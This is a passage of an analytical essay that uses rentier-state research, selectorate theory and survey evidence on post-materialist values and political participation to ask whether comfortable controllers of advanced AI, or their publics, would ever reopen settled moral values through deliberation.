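Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. They are wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare it with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, and one man then ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's small circle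 kept the money.

Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler faced a credible threat of revolt and spent money to prevent one. The number of supporters a ruler depends on may also matter. Their explanation agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites make concessions when the poor can threaten them. But Omanis gained much more in clinics and schools than in power over the government.

The theory that government spending reduces dissent even suggests that generous rulers will face fewer demands for consultation. Satisfied controllers might give everyone a long, comfortable life and find that few people asked for anything else. That would be far better than life in Equatorial Guinea and would refute the gloomiest forecasts of an intelligence curse, but it could also leave settled values unchanged.

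A ruler who wants healthy subjects has to build hospitals, but can find out what they think without giving them a vote. Oil states already spend money on people who have little say in decisions, and AI could make it easier to listen to those people without giving them more say.

### Parliaments with oil

Norway is the usual counterexample. It has a great deal of oil and an investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, yet it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and it had honest officials, working courts and a critical press decades before anyone found oil in its waters. For this reason, Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised its finance ministry, doubts that countries at a different stage can easily copy it.

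Norwegians have also used their institutions to discuss what the money is for. In 2004 the country adopted ethical guidelines for the fund, after a committee looked for principles that people with different moral views could share. This is a small example of what the long reflection would need, since nothing forced a rich government to ask whether it should profit from makers of cluster bombs, for example.

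However, Norwegians still pay for most of their government, since oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway therefore doesn't show that good institutions could survive if the state didn't need taxpayers at all, and the controllers of AI might not need taxpayers or anyone else.

Kuwait is a harder test because it depends on oil far more. Before oil, its rulers relied on money from merchants, who expected a say in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the government less accountable to them. Yet Kuwait was already rich when it adopted a constitution in 1962 with an elected assembly that could reject laws and remove ministers. Its emirs suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

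While it sat, Kuwait's assembly could act against the emir's wishes. In 1999 the emir decreed that women could vote and stand for election, but the assembly, which only men had elected, rejected the decree. It accepted the change in 2005. So an oil-funded ruler shared the power to decide a basic question of values, and the assembly was at first more conservative on it than he was. Most of Kuwait's residents had no part in either decision because they are foreign workers.

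Other Gulf rulers prefer advisory councils. The king of Saudi Arabia appoints all 150 members of its consultative council. Oman's ruler set up a council in 1991, let all adult citizens vote for it from 2003 and gave it some power over legislation after protests in 2011. Qatar first held elections for most seats on its council in 2021 and abolished those elections by referendum in 2024.

The simplest form of rentier theory doesn't predict any of these councils, since the rulers hardly need to bargain over taxes. They may instead want legitimacy, information or a way to keep leading families content. The councils are evidence that rulers with plenty of money still consult, but much weaker evidence that they reopen settled values, because rulers gave most councils little power to decide anything and have shut the strongest one for long periods when it became inconvenient.

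### Buyers, protectors and competitors

Rentier states, as Mahdavy defines them, live on money from abroad, so they need foreign customers. Many also need foreign protection. Kuwait's ruler had governed without the elected assembly for four years when Iraq invaded in August 1990. The ruling family fled and depended on an American-led coalition to get the country back. That October, when it needed both its own people and its allies, the exiled family met leading Kuwaitis, including members of the opposition, and promised to restore the constitution. Voters elected a new assembly in 1992.

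Oil rulers depend on foreign buyers and protectors, so they are never as secure as controllers whose AI systems could make what they needed and defend them. Such self-sufficient controllers would therefore probably have even less need to consult anyone than oil rulers do. Foreign dependence doesn't always help an oil state's people, though, because buyers usually want a steady supply of oil and protectors often prefer a ruler they know.

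AI companies may also never be able to live like oil states. A rent lasts only while competitors can't offer the same thing for less. If the most expensive oil that buyers need costs $60 a barrel to extract, the price will be about $60, and a country that can extract oil for $10 a barrel will keep about $50 even in a competitive market. Its rivals can't copy its geology, but an AI company's rivals can train a model that is nearly as good, and customers can switch to it. Developers would then have to cut prices and spend what they earned on the next model, so much of the benefit would go to users.

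This is a good reason to doubt that several evenly matched companies would end up living idly off rents. It is less reassuring about governments, because a state can tax every developer in its territory, whichever one wins. In the oil industry, companies kept most of the rents until governments grew strong enough to take them. The profits could also go to whoever owned something that developers couldn't easily copy, such as advanced chip factories or power stations.

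Competition could end as well, if one developer pulled far ahead or the leaders merged or came to an agreement. Satisfied controllers, by definition, face little or no competition. The objection is therefore strongest for the years before that, when rivals still have to please their customers. Even then, a company would learn from its sales what people wanted to buy, which is a poor guide to how they think AI systems should treat farm animals or digital minds.

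## How does the number of supporters a ruler needs affect what the ruler provides?

Every ruler so far has depended on some people. Even an oil-rich ruler, who may not need taxpayers, still needs soldiers, police and officials. According to selectorate theory, the fewer people a ruler depends on, the more the ruler will spend on those people rather than on things that benefit the whole country.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group of those people whose support keeps the leader in office. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine the size of the coalition. In a one-party state,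 the selectorate may be the party's members and the coalition a few powerful officials. A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* also applies the theory to companies, where shareholders vote, so it could cover an AI company as well as a government.

### Why a few supporters stay loyal

In the model, the leader has a fixed sum to spend each period. The leader can spend it on public goods, such as the rule of law, and on private goods, such as bribes or state contracts, which benefit only their recipients. The leader keeps the rest. A challenger tries to win over enough of the leader's supporters by offering them more. But a successful challenger will then rebuild the coalition from the people he or she likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they are. A supporter who changes sides therefore has only a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition.

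Suppose a ruler has 100 to spend in each period and needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. To keep things simple, there are only private goods, and people value income in the next period at 0.9 of the same income now. A challenger can promise all 100 to the ruler's supporters, or 10 each, but after that each has a 1 in 100 chance of receiving anything. The least the ruler must spend to match this offer is

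100 × (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × W/S),

which is about 10. Each supporter gets about 1 in every period, and the ruler keeps 90. If the selectorate had only 20 members, a defector would have an even chance of staying in the coalition, and the ruler would have to spend about 18.

A ruler can spend less on patient supporters, because they care more about the steady income they would lose. If people valued the next period's income at half of today's, the ruler with the large selectorate would have to spend about 50. Supporters who expected to live for centuries might settle for very little.

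Leaders therefore prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate, as in a dictatorship where everyone can vote in rigged elections. People outside the coalition want it to be larger. Members of a small coalition don't want to share their rewards with newcomers, but beyond a certain size they gain from further growth, because it forces the leader to spend more on them. If that's right, the few people around a powerful controller of AI would be among the last to ask for wider participation.

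### Ten supporters or a thousand

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare coalitions of 10 and 100 to show why larger ones get more public goods. Their reasoning also applies to a deliberation about settled values. Suppose the deliberation would cost 100 and be worth 1 to each member of the coalition. If the ruler shared out the 100 instead, each member would get 10 in a coalition of 10, but only 1 in a coalition of 100.

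| Members of the coalition | Each member's share of the 100 | Value of the deliberation to each | What members prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | The money |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | The deliberation |

The ruler convenes the deliberation only if the coalition has more than 100 members. That threshold is the deliberation's cost divided by its value to each member, so if that value were 0.01, the coalition would need more than 10,000 members.

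The deliberation's value to everyone else doesn't affect the ruler's choice. If it were worth 1 to each of eight billion people, its total value would be 80 million times its cost of 100, but a ruler with 10 supporters would still give the money to those supporters instead.

### Does coalition size really matter?

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the book that made the theory well known, the same four political scientists reported that countries with larger coalitions had faster growth, more civil liberties, better public health and less corruption. But their measures were crude, with only five possible values for coalition size and three for selectorate size.

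Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in the book's statistics. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so researchers need to separate the effect of coalition size from other effects of democracy. The book tried to do this by removing the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size could predict and then controlling for the rest. This attributes everything the two measures have in common to coalition size, so the estimated effect of coalition size is exactly what it would have been without any control for democracy.

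When Clarke and Stone corrected the mistake, 28 of the book's 70 results for coalition size were no longer statistically significant and 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, the book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times the corrected estimate.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted this criticism of their method but presented new tests in which coalition size still predicted both public and private goods. Two of them, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, later developed a finer measure of coalition size in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022). It generally did better than eight standard measures of regime type at accounting for 30 measures of what governments provide, even among autocracies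 alone.

The new measure averages four scores based on experts' ratings of each country: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party, and whether power passes within a family, an army or a single party. None of these is a count of supporters. A country scores highly if competition for power is open, so the results may show that open competition leads to public goods, whatever the size of the coalition.

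A study within one country avoids some of these problems. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith worked out coalition sizes for Tanzania's districts from the country's electoral rules. Districts with smaller coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. This fits the theory only if roads count as a private good, which is debatable.

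In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) also studied when leaders change the size of their coalitions. They estimated each leader's risk of a revolution or a coup. Leaders tended to widen the coalition when revolution was the greater danger, and to shrink it by purging disloyal members when a coup was. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual revolutions and coups did, presumably because leaders often act in time to prevent a revolution or coup. These results agree with Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites share power when they fear revolt.

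The theory also predicts that leaders will widen the coalition when their supporters think the leader is dying. Supporters become less loyal once they expect the rewards to stop, so the leader seeks more supporters and leaves most of the burden of rewarding them to a successor. Controllers kept healthy by AI medicine would not have this reason to share power. They might also provide less over time. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in office, although time in office has less effect than the size of the coalition.

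### Who the supporters are

The theory assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, think this is why it explains East Asia poorly. South Korea and Taiwan grew very fast under small ruling groups that invested in schools and infrastructure. By the book's measures, China and North Korea had coalitions and selectorates of the same size for nearly the whole period, yet China's economy grew quickly after the reforms of 1978 and North Korea's did not. Gallagher and Hanson argue that China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, changed the ruling group's membership, not its size, by giving more influence to provincial officials who gained from reform.

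If each of the 10 supporters valued the deliberation at 11 instead of 1, they would prefer it to a payment of 10, and the ruler would convene it. So a small coalition that cared a great deal about getting values right could do better than a large, indifferent one.

Gallagher and Hanson also object that the theory treats public goods as a single bundle, in which a ruler who provides more schools must also allow more freedom of speech. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* had added the threat of revolution to the theory. In their model, rulers respond either by providing more public goods or by suppressing freedoms that help rebels organise, depending partly on where the government's revenue comes from. But real rulers often do both. When Chinese state companies laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, the government expanded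 welfare programmes and paid many striking workers what they were owed, but also arrested labour activists.

A ruler who provides hospitals generously could still see good reason to refuse a deliberation about values. Like freedom of assembly, such a deliberation brings people together and may give them shared demands.

Another problem is that it may be hard to say who is in the coalition. Gallagher and Hanson's later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, points out that many autocracies have no formal rules for changing the leader, or none that matter. The same could be true of whoever ends up controlling AI.

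### When machines replace supporters

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) draws on selectorate theory to explain how AI could concentrate power. A dictator whose soldiers, police and officials were obedient AI systems would no longer need a coalition of human supporters. The paper adds that AI supporters would be easier to make permanently loyal than human ones, because people can store an AI system's values and copy them exactly. A regime could therefore preserve its values for a very long time.

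A coalition could shrink in this way without any change to the constitution. Everyone might keep the vote while the number of people whose support mattered fell from millions to a few dozen. Those few would also be more loyal, because a smaller W/S would make a defector less likely to find a place in a new ruler's coalition.

The coalition might never shrink to zero. Somebody has to be able to repair and retrain the AI systems, and anyone who could turn those systems against the ruler would be an essential supporter. In the earlier example, even a ruler who needs only one supporter has to pay that person about 10 out of every 100, because a challenger could offer them the whole 100. But that supporter would still prefer the money to a deliberation worth 1.

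A ruler who needs no supporters stops paying them, and the theory then predicts little. It assumes that leaders want first to stay in power and then to control as much money as possible, but it doesn't cover what they want to spend it on. That depends on their own tastes, including any curiosity or doubt they have about their values.

Such a ruler would have no political reason to hold a deliberation, but nobody could stop one either. Mikhail Gorbachev's economic reforms met entrenched opposition from Soviet Communist Party officials, whereas a ruler whose officials were obedient machines could carry out any reform. Results would probably vary a lot between rulers. Gallagher and Hanson cite research that found both the best and the worst economic performance in authoritarian states, whose rulers still had some supporters to satisfy.

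### One controller or ten billion people

A sole controller who cared a little about what is good for everyone might still spend nothing on it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, explains this using the idea of a moral public good, which is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone but be glad to contribute if everyone else did.

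In their model, people can spend money on three things. "Basics" are ordinary comforts, which matter less and less as a person gets more of them. "Self-sims" are things that only the buyer values, such as simulations of themselves. "Consensium" is anything that everyone values, perhaps new civilisations full of happy people. A person's wellbeing is

√(own basics) + 0.025 × (own self-sims) + 0.000000000005 × (all consensium),

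with each measured in dollars. A dollar of self-sims is therefore worth five billion times as much to the buyer as a dollar of consensium. The table shows how people would spend a total of $100 trillion.

| Who has the money | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | $400 | Almost all | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

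The people in the bottom row are no kinder than the controller. But if they agree on a tax, each dollar one of them gives up puts $10 billion into consensium. That is worth 0.05 to the person, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. The agreement wouldn't be worth making with fewer than five billion people. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor are very unsure how much people will prefer their private projects, but they think ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, so sharing power among that many people might be enough.

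They doubt that people would manage this without a government that can tax them, because each person does best if everyone else pays. In one of their examples, 1,000 people each value a dollar of consensium at one cent. A contract would require each signatory to pay $1, but only if at least 900 people sign. Each signatory would then get something worth $9 to them for $1, yet in the model the contract has only about a 33% chance of success.

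If a deliberation about values is like consensium, a single controller would never fund it, but billions of people might vote for it even if each cared about it no more than the controller did. This resembles the conclusion of selectorate theory, except that here nobody is buying political support.

However, the conclusion depends on what people want. Suppose everyone wants 1 unit of resources for themselves, has no use for more and cares very slightly about a shared good. A controller with 1,000 units would keep 1 and spend 999 on the shared good. A hundred people sharing 1,000 units would keep 100 and spend 900 on it, even if they acted together. This may better describe satisfied controllers, who already have abundance. Forethought replies that people with limited wants may end up with a small share of the resources, because those who always want more will take bigger risks to get them.

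Some people might also spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes regardless of how much good it does, roughly as people give to charity today. The number of controllers would then make no difference.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor describe one reason even a sole controller with unlimited wants might fund consensium. If the universe contains huge numbers of similar decision-makers, the controller could treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and give up self-sims expecting the others to do the same. This idea, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, relies on a disputed theory of rational choice that the controller would have to accept.

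### Is a debate about values a public good?

Both arguments assume that everyone in the group would welcome the deliberation. Like a public good, its results would affect everyone, but they might leave some people, such as the owners of AI workers, worse off.

Suppose 60% of the coalition would gain 1 from the deliberation and 40% would lose 1. The ruler can't ignore the losers, because in the model the ruler needs every member's support. Even if the ruler can compensate them with money, the average gain is only 0.2, so the deliberation is better than sharing out the 100 only if the coalition has more than 500 members. If half the members would lose, no coalition is large enough.

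Some parts of a deliberation are closer to a public good than others. Research into whether digital minds can suffer produces knowledge that anyone can use, whereas a binding decision to free them takes something from their owners. How much someone gains from a deliberation also depends on their motives. Somebody who wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, might value a deliberation even if it went against them, while somebody who only wants their present values to prevail has little to gain from one.

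The expense may not be much of an obstacle for controllers with abundant resources. If AI systems did most of the work and the cost fell from 100 to 1, a coalition of two would be enough in the original example. Members' potential losses would then matter much more. Almost everyone in a small coalition has privileges that a deliberation might end, while most members of a coalition of billions have none. Larger coalitions could therefore still be more willing to reopen settled values, but the reason would be that their members have less to lose, not that the cost is spread more widely.

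That would not be true of every question. Billions of people might lose cheap meat or cheap AI labour if a deliberation ended in favour of farm animals or digital minds, and a ruler who needed those people's support would have good reason to avoid the subject.

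## Would a comfortable public demand a debate about values?

Controllers who need wide support will reopen settled values only if enough of their supporters want them to. Social scientists disagree about whether comfortable people would want this. Some argue that people who no longer worry about food, rent and safety care more about ideals and ask for more say in how their society works. Others think that most people get involved in politics only when something goes wrong for them.

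### Security and ideals

The best-known supporter of the first view was Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who pointed out that wealth had not made Kuwait and Libya model democracies. He proposed it in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) and reviewed 35 years of evidence in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008).

His argument combines two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about whatever they need and are short of. Hungry or frightened people put food and safety first, while secure people give more weight to belonging, self-expression and intellectual satisfaction. The socialisation hypothesis is that people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. A long period of prosperity therefore changes a society's values slowly, as people who grew up secure replace those who did not.

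Inglehart called the older priorities materialist and the newer ones post-materialist. To measure them, interviewers ask people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting free speech. Anyone who picks the first two counts as a materialist, anyone who picks the last two as a post-materialist, and everyone else as mixed. A longer version has three sets of four goals and adds items such as economic growth, fighting crime, more say at work and a society where ideas count.

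In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those aged 18 to 25. Surveys over the next 35 years showed that the young did not become more materialist as they aged. In the early 1970s there were about four materialists for every post-materialist in Western Europe and about three in the United States. By 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead in Western Europe and twice as numerous as materialists in the United States. In Pakistan, materialists still outnumbered post-materialists by 55 to 1.

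Opinion on some basic moral questions changed too. Across five West European countries, the share of people who thought that men had more right than women to scarce jobs fell from 34% in 1990 to 20% in 2006. The share who thought homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. These changes happened without anyone organizing a long reflection. *The Rise of Postmaterialist Values and Changing Religious Orientations* (1989) reports that post-materialists are more likely than materialists to spend time thinking about the meaning of life, which is probably the closest these surveys come to measuring interest in such a reflection.

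The shift had slowed by 2006, when the youngest adults in Western Europe were no more post-materialist than people born just after the war. Inglehart blamed stagnant incomes, cuts to the welfare state and youth unemployment. Abundance from AI could remove those causes if people shared it widely. But if the socialisation hypothesis is right, the change would depend on one generation replacing another, and AI medicine might let people live for centuries. Most of the public would then be people who grew up and formed their values before the abundance arrived.

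### Doubts about the measure

In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (1993), Duch and Taylor reject the socialisation hypothesis. They found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers. The state of the economy mattered only at the time of the interview, and younger people scored higher because they had more education. If they are right, a public could become post-materialist within a few years of becoming rich and change back in the next slump. Inglehart agreed that answers move with current conditions, especially inflation, but thought these effects were temporary.

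Others doubt that the questions measure a single set of values. *Global attitude measurement* tested the World Values Survey's scale and found that one underlying trait could not account for the answers. *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999) builds on earlier research in which Americans' answers to the four-goal question looked basically random. There are six ways to choose two goals from four, so if people chose at random, a sixth would count as materialist, a sixth as post-materialist and two-thirds as mixed. Random answers can't produce a ratio of 12 to 1, but they could make a country look more evenly balanced than it is.

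Growing wealth has not brought the world's values together either. World Values Survey data from 76 countries show that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, although the pace slowed. The gap grew most on questions of tolerance and obedience, mainly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest. In the first surveys to ask, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis said obedience was an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% and 49% did. Richer countries in Europe tended to have more distinctive values. This link was weaker in Asia, where attitudes on the most divisive questions changed little overall, even though many economies grew very fast. Security may lead people to question inherited values in some cultures and not in others.

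### What richer voters care about

Inglehart's surveys ask about goals for the country. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, studied what people vote on. In their model, a voter's satisfaction with a party's policies is

(1 − w) × material interests + w × values,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with income. Poor people's values may be just as strong, but poor people can less easily afford to vote on them.

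Enke and colleagues tested the assumption in an online survey of 1,198 Americans, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Respondents gave their opinions on five economic issues, such as health care and the minimum wage, and five social ones, such as abortion and immigration. They then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each would affect their vote.

People with household incomes below $10,000 gave each of the five social issues about 8.4 points out of 100, and people with at least $150,000 gave each about 9.5. The total for social issues was therefore only five or six points higher in the richest group, at about 47.5 compared with 42, and that group still gave slightly more than half its points to economic issues. Religion made a bigger difference, with the most religious respondents giving each social issue about 3 points more than the least religious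 did.

Across the whole sample, health care came first with 15.4 points, and affirmative action and minorities came last with 6.3. The list did not include AI or the treatment of animals, so we don't know how they would have ranked. But the results suggest that people start out caring noticeably less about questions of value than about their own health and money.

The values that Enke and colleagues studied are opinions people already hold, which matters more for the doubt about reopening. They measured how much weight people give these opinions, and respondents with more extreme opinions on a social issue gave that issue more points. In one of their datasets, people with clearly conservative moral values were more likely to vote Republican than people with clearly liberal ones, by 60 percentage points in the richest third of the population and 46 in the poorest third. A richer public might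 therefore argue harder about values without wanting to reconsider its own.

They also found that rich people with liberal moral values were over 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor people with conservative moral values were to vote Republican. Since Democrats generally favour higher taxes on the rich, many comfortable people evidently will support a cause that leaves them worse off. That is encouraging if a deliberation might end cheap meat or cheap AI labour. The evidence is correlational, though, and a voter who accepts a higher tax bill may still object to losing a way of life.

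### People who would rather not be asked

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans don't want to make political decisions, advise the people who make them or even know the details. They base this on a 1998 national survey and on focus groups around the country. They compare the democracy people want to a stealth bomber, which everyone knows exists but which seldom shows up on radar. In their account, people would rather do other things, but like to know that they could step in if something ever affected them badly enough.

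This seems to conflict with the popularity of proposals to give ordinary people more power. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse reply that people dislike taking part in politics, but they dislike watching officials use their position to enrich themselves even more, and they ask for a say to prevent that. On this account, controllers who governed well and lived modestly would face very little pressure to consult anyone, but they might provoke the public into taking an interest if they openly kept the best galaxies for themselves.

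Theiss-Morse (2002), in *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy*, quotes a woman who went to city council meetings only while a class required it. She stopped because, she said, "Wheel of Fortune is on. I'm comfortable. It's cold out." A man in the focus groups instead said that people have to spend eight hours a day earning enough to pay the bills. Abundance would free up his time, but it would also make staying home even more pleasant for her.

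Another obstacle is that people overestimate how far others agree with them. In the 1998 survey, 80% of respondents believed that Americans broadly agreed about the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% named crime, the most common answer. People who think that everyone shares the same goals tend to see political argument as pointless bickering, and 86% of respondents said that elected officials should stop talking and act. If a comfortable public assumed that everyone already agreed about what matters, it would see little point in a debate about values.

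The United States was prosperous in 1998, and no single worry stood out. That could leave room for other subjects, but it also means that no grievance united large numbers of people. Asking people to name the most important problem is also a poor way to detect interest in settled values. If the treatment of digital minds were a terrible mistake that made everyone else's life easier, few people would think of it as a problem.

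A more worrying explanation for these attitudes is that some people care little for democracy. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse assume that people at least want to keep the option of stepping in, but a later paper, *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?*, questions their commitment to democracy. People who lack that commitment might not object if controllers took the option away.

### Who turns up

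The stealth thesis predicts that people will want less involvement in politics if politics becomes more honest. Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (*Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, 2010) tested this by asking 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then asking the same question about more influence. Only 8% answered as the thesis predicts, while 62% said they would be more interested in a cleaner system and less interested in a more corrupt one. The other 30% gave the same answer to both questions. If people behave as they answered, honest controllers would face more demand for participation.

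In a larger survey, 83% of people had at least some interest in attending a session where citizens discuss public issues. Younger people, racial minorities and people with lower incomes were more interested, the reverse of the usual pattern for voting and campaigning. Interest was about the same whether the session would last an hour or a day. It rose if a member of Congress would be there, which suggests that people prefer to talk to someone with the power to act.

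Saying yes to a hypothetical meeting takes no effort, so Neblo and colleagues also invited people in 13 congressional districts to a real online discussion of immigration with their member of Congress. Of the people asked, 65% agreed to take part, and 34% of those who received a place attended. If everyone who agreed had received a place, about 22% of the people asked would have attended. The figure for the whole population is probably lower, because the researchers recruited from a panel of people who regularly answer surveys.

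People with jobs were much less willing to take part, so a public that no longer had to work after the transition to advanced AI might be more willing. People who trusted the government were also more willing. But so were people with lower incomes, which suggests that comfort might reduce interest. These patterns all come from Americans in 2006, and it's hard to say which would matter most in a world of abundance.

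Citizens' assemblies take far more time than an hour online. Organisers choose people by lot to study a question, often over several weekends, and recommend an answer. Most of those invited decline. Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), which discusses research by the political scientist Vincent Jacquet, gives acceptance rates of 1% for an American project, 3% in Belgium and about 6% in Ontario and the Netherlands. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* gives a higher average of 15%, ranging from 4% for the most demanding assemblies to 30%. The two accounts presumably cover different assemblies.

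Such low rates don't prevent an assembly from meeting. When British Columbia set one up to study its voting system, 1,715 people responded to 23,034 invitations, far more than enough for an assembly of 158. The bigger problem is that people who accept tend to be better off, more partisan and more confident than those who refuse. Organisers can partly correct for this, as Climate Assembly UK did by sending a fifth of its 30,000 letters to people in the poorest postcodes.

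These people were answering an invitation, however, and had not demanded an assembly themselves. Neblo and colleagues cite a survey in which 85% of the people who had never attended a meeting on public issues said that nobody had invited them to one. Many people may be willing to take part but never demand the chance. This is one argument for rules like those in some American states, where voters decide at fixed intervals whether to call a constitutional convention.

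### Would contented people go along with it?

The public might not need to demand a long reflection if it were willing to accept one. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, argues that most people are "satisficers", who stop looking for improvements once their main needs are met, and that few care about making the distant future as good as possible. But if AI gave them more than they want, as it easily could, they would have no strong reason to oppose a society that prevents catastrophes and encourages moral progress.

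Arel expects acceptance to turn gradually into support. As people overcome hunger, illness and insecurity, they will have more energy for meaning, wisdom and the welfare of others, and will care more about humanity's ultimate fate. AI mentors could help them make wise decisions. Those who preferred a modest utopia could keep it for as long as they liked, because the universe is so large. Nobody could settle space beyond the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until the reflection was complete.

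This is a more plausible route than mass demand because it requires so little of people. But Arel describes human nature in two ways that don't fit together well. His argument needs people to be easy enough to satisfy that they won't resist the reflection, yet he also says that once they have a better future they will probably want a still better one. People who stop wanting more once they are satisfied may never be more than indifferent to the reflection, while people who always want more may want more land, status or children, and object to staying in the solar system.

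Arel acknowledges much of this. The obstacles he lists include rising expectations, competition for status, impatience to settle space and people who reject the idea of moral progress. He also warns that a powerful group, or even a democratic majority, might choose to lock in its current values.

His argument also assumes that somebody wants to set up the reflection. He hopes AI companies will, and notes that many of their leaders have endorsed principles about sharing the benefits of AI. Some leaders may want a reflection now, but the doubt is whether they will still want one once they are satisfied. Even if a contented public would accept a reflection, it would probably also accept not having one.

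### When opinion itself is cheap to change

Arel treats public opinion as developing by itself, with some encouragement. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that can pay to change it. In each period the elite wants one of two policies, and its preference may change between periods. It needs the support of at least half the public to enact the policy it prefers. The cost of persuasion rises steeply with the number of people it must persuade.

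Suppose the elite values its preferred policy at 1, and shifting a share x of the public costs 25x². If the elite thinks only about the present, it will pay to shift up to 20% of the public, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. It can therefore profitably overcome a 65% majority against it, which requires a 15-point shift costing 0.56, but not an 80% majority, which requires a 30-point shift costing 2.25. If AI reduces the cost of persuasion to a tenth, shifting half the public costs about 0.63, so the elite can profitably overcome even unanimous opposition.

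An elite that thinks ahead has a reason to keep the public evenly divided, because it can then cheaply win a majority for either policy. Kunievsky finds that a single elite moves opinion towards an even split faster when persuasion is cheaper. Two opposed elites that take turns in power may instead each try to build a majority too large for the other to reverse, which is at least 70% in Kunievsky's example. But when persuasion is very cheap, either elite can reverse any majority, and both go back to dividing the public.

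Unlike this elite, satisfied controllers would presumably want to keep settled values as they are in every period, so they would have no reason to divide the public in advance. They could leave opinion alone until a majority favoured reopening and then win back just enough people to block it. If 60% of the public wanted a debate, moving 10 points would cost 0.25 at the old price and 0.025 at the new one. The campaign for a debate would keep falling slightly short without anyone needing to ban it.

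Arel's AI mentors would be a very effective means of doing this, if the controllers trained them.

The model is theoretical and uses no data on real elites or persuasion. It assumes that opinion changes only when an elite spends resources to change it, so it leaves out campaigners, surprising discoveries about animal minds, and independent AI advisers that warn people about manipulation. Any of these could make persuasion much harder. Kunievsky also leaves open what the elite wants. Controllers who sincerely favoured a reflection could use the same methods to build support for it, although a public that AI had persuaded to reflect might not judge the results reliably.

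### Asking without being able to insist

The elite Kunievsky describes spends money on persuasion only because it needs a majority. Controllers who didn't need one could skip the persuasion. If they needed their people even less than the rulers of oil states do, surveys of what people want would predict very little about what happens.

Controllers might still hold consultations and ignore them, but this could make people angrier. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse ran an experiment in which a self-interested person made a decision that affected others. People who had been able to say what they wanted beforehand were much more upset by the outcome than people who had not. Theiss-Morse attributes this to the first group knowing that the decision-maker had heard them and gone ahead anyway. Such anger might lead people to demand real power more strongly, or to stay out of the next consultation.

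Even people who like being consulted don't generally insist on making the final decision. In *America at 250* (2026), the Program for Public Consultation's May survey of Americans, overwhelming majorities of both parties wanted members of Congress to respond publicly to the findings of public consultations and give them major consideration. Only a small minority thought the majority view of the public should always decide how members vote. That attitude is sensible when voters can remove their representatives at the next election, but it would give people no power over controllers who couldn't be removed.

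## Do secure rulers consult the public to gain legitimacy?

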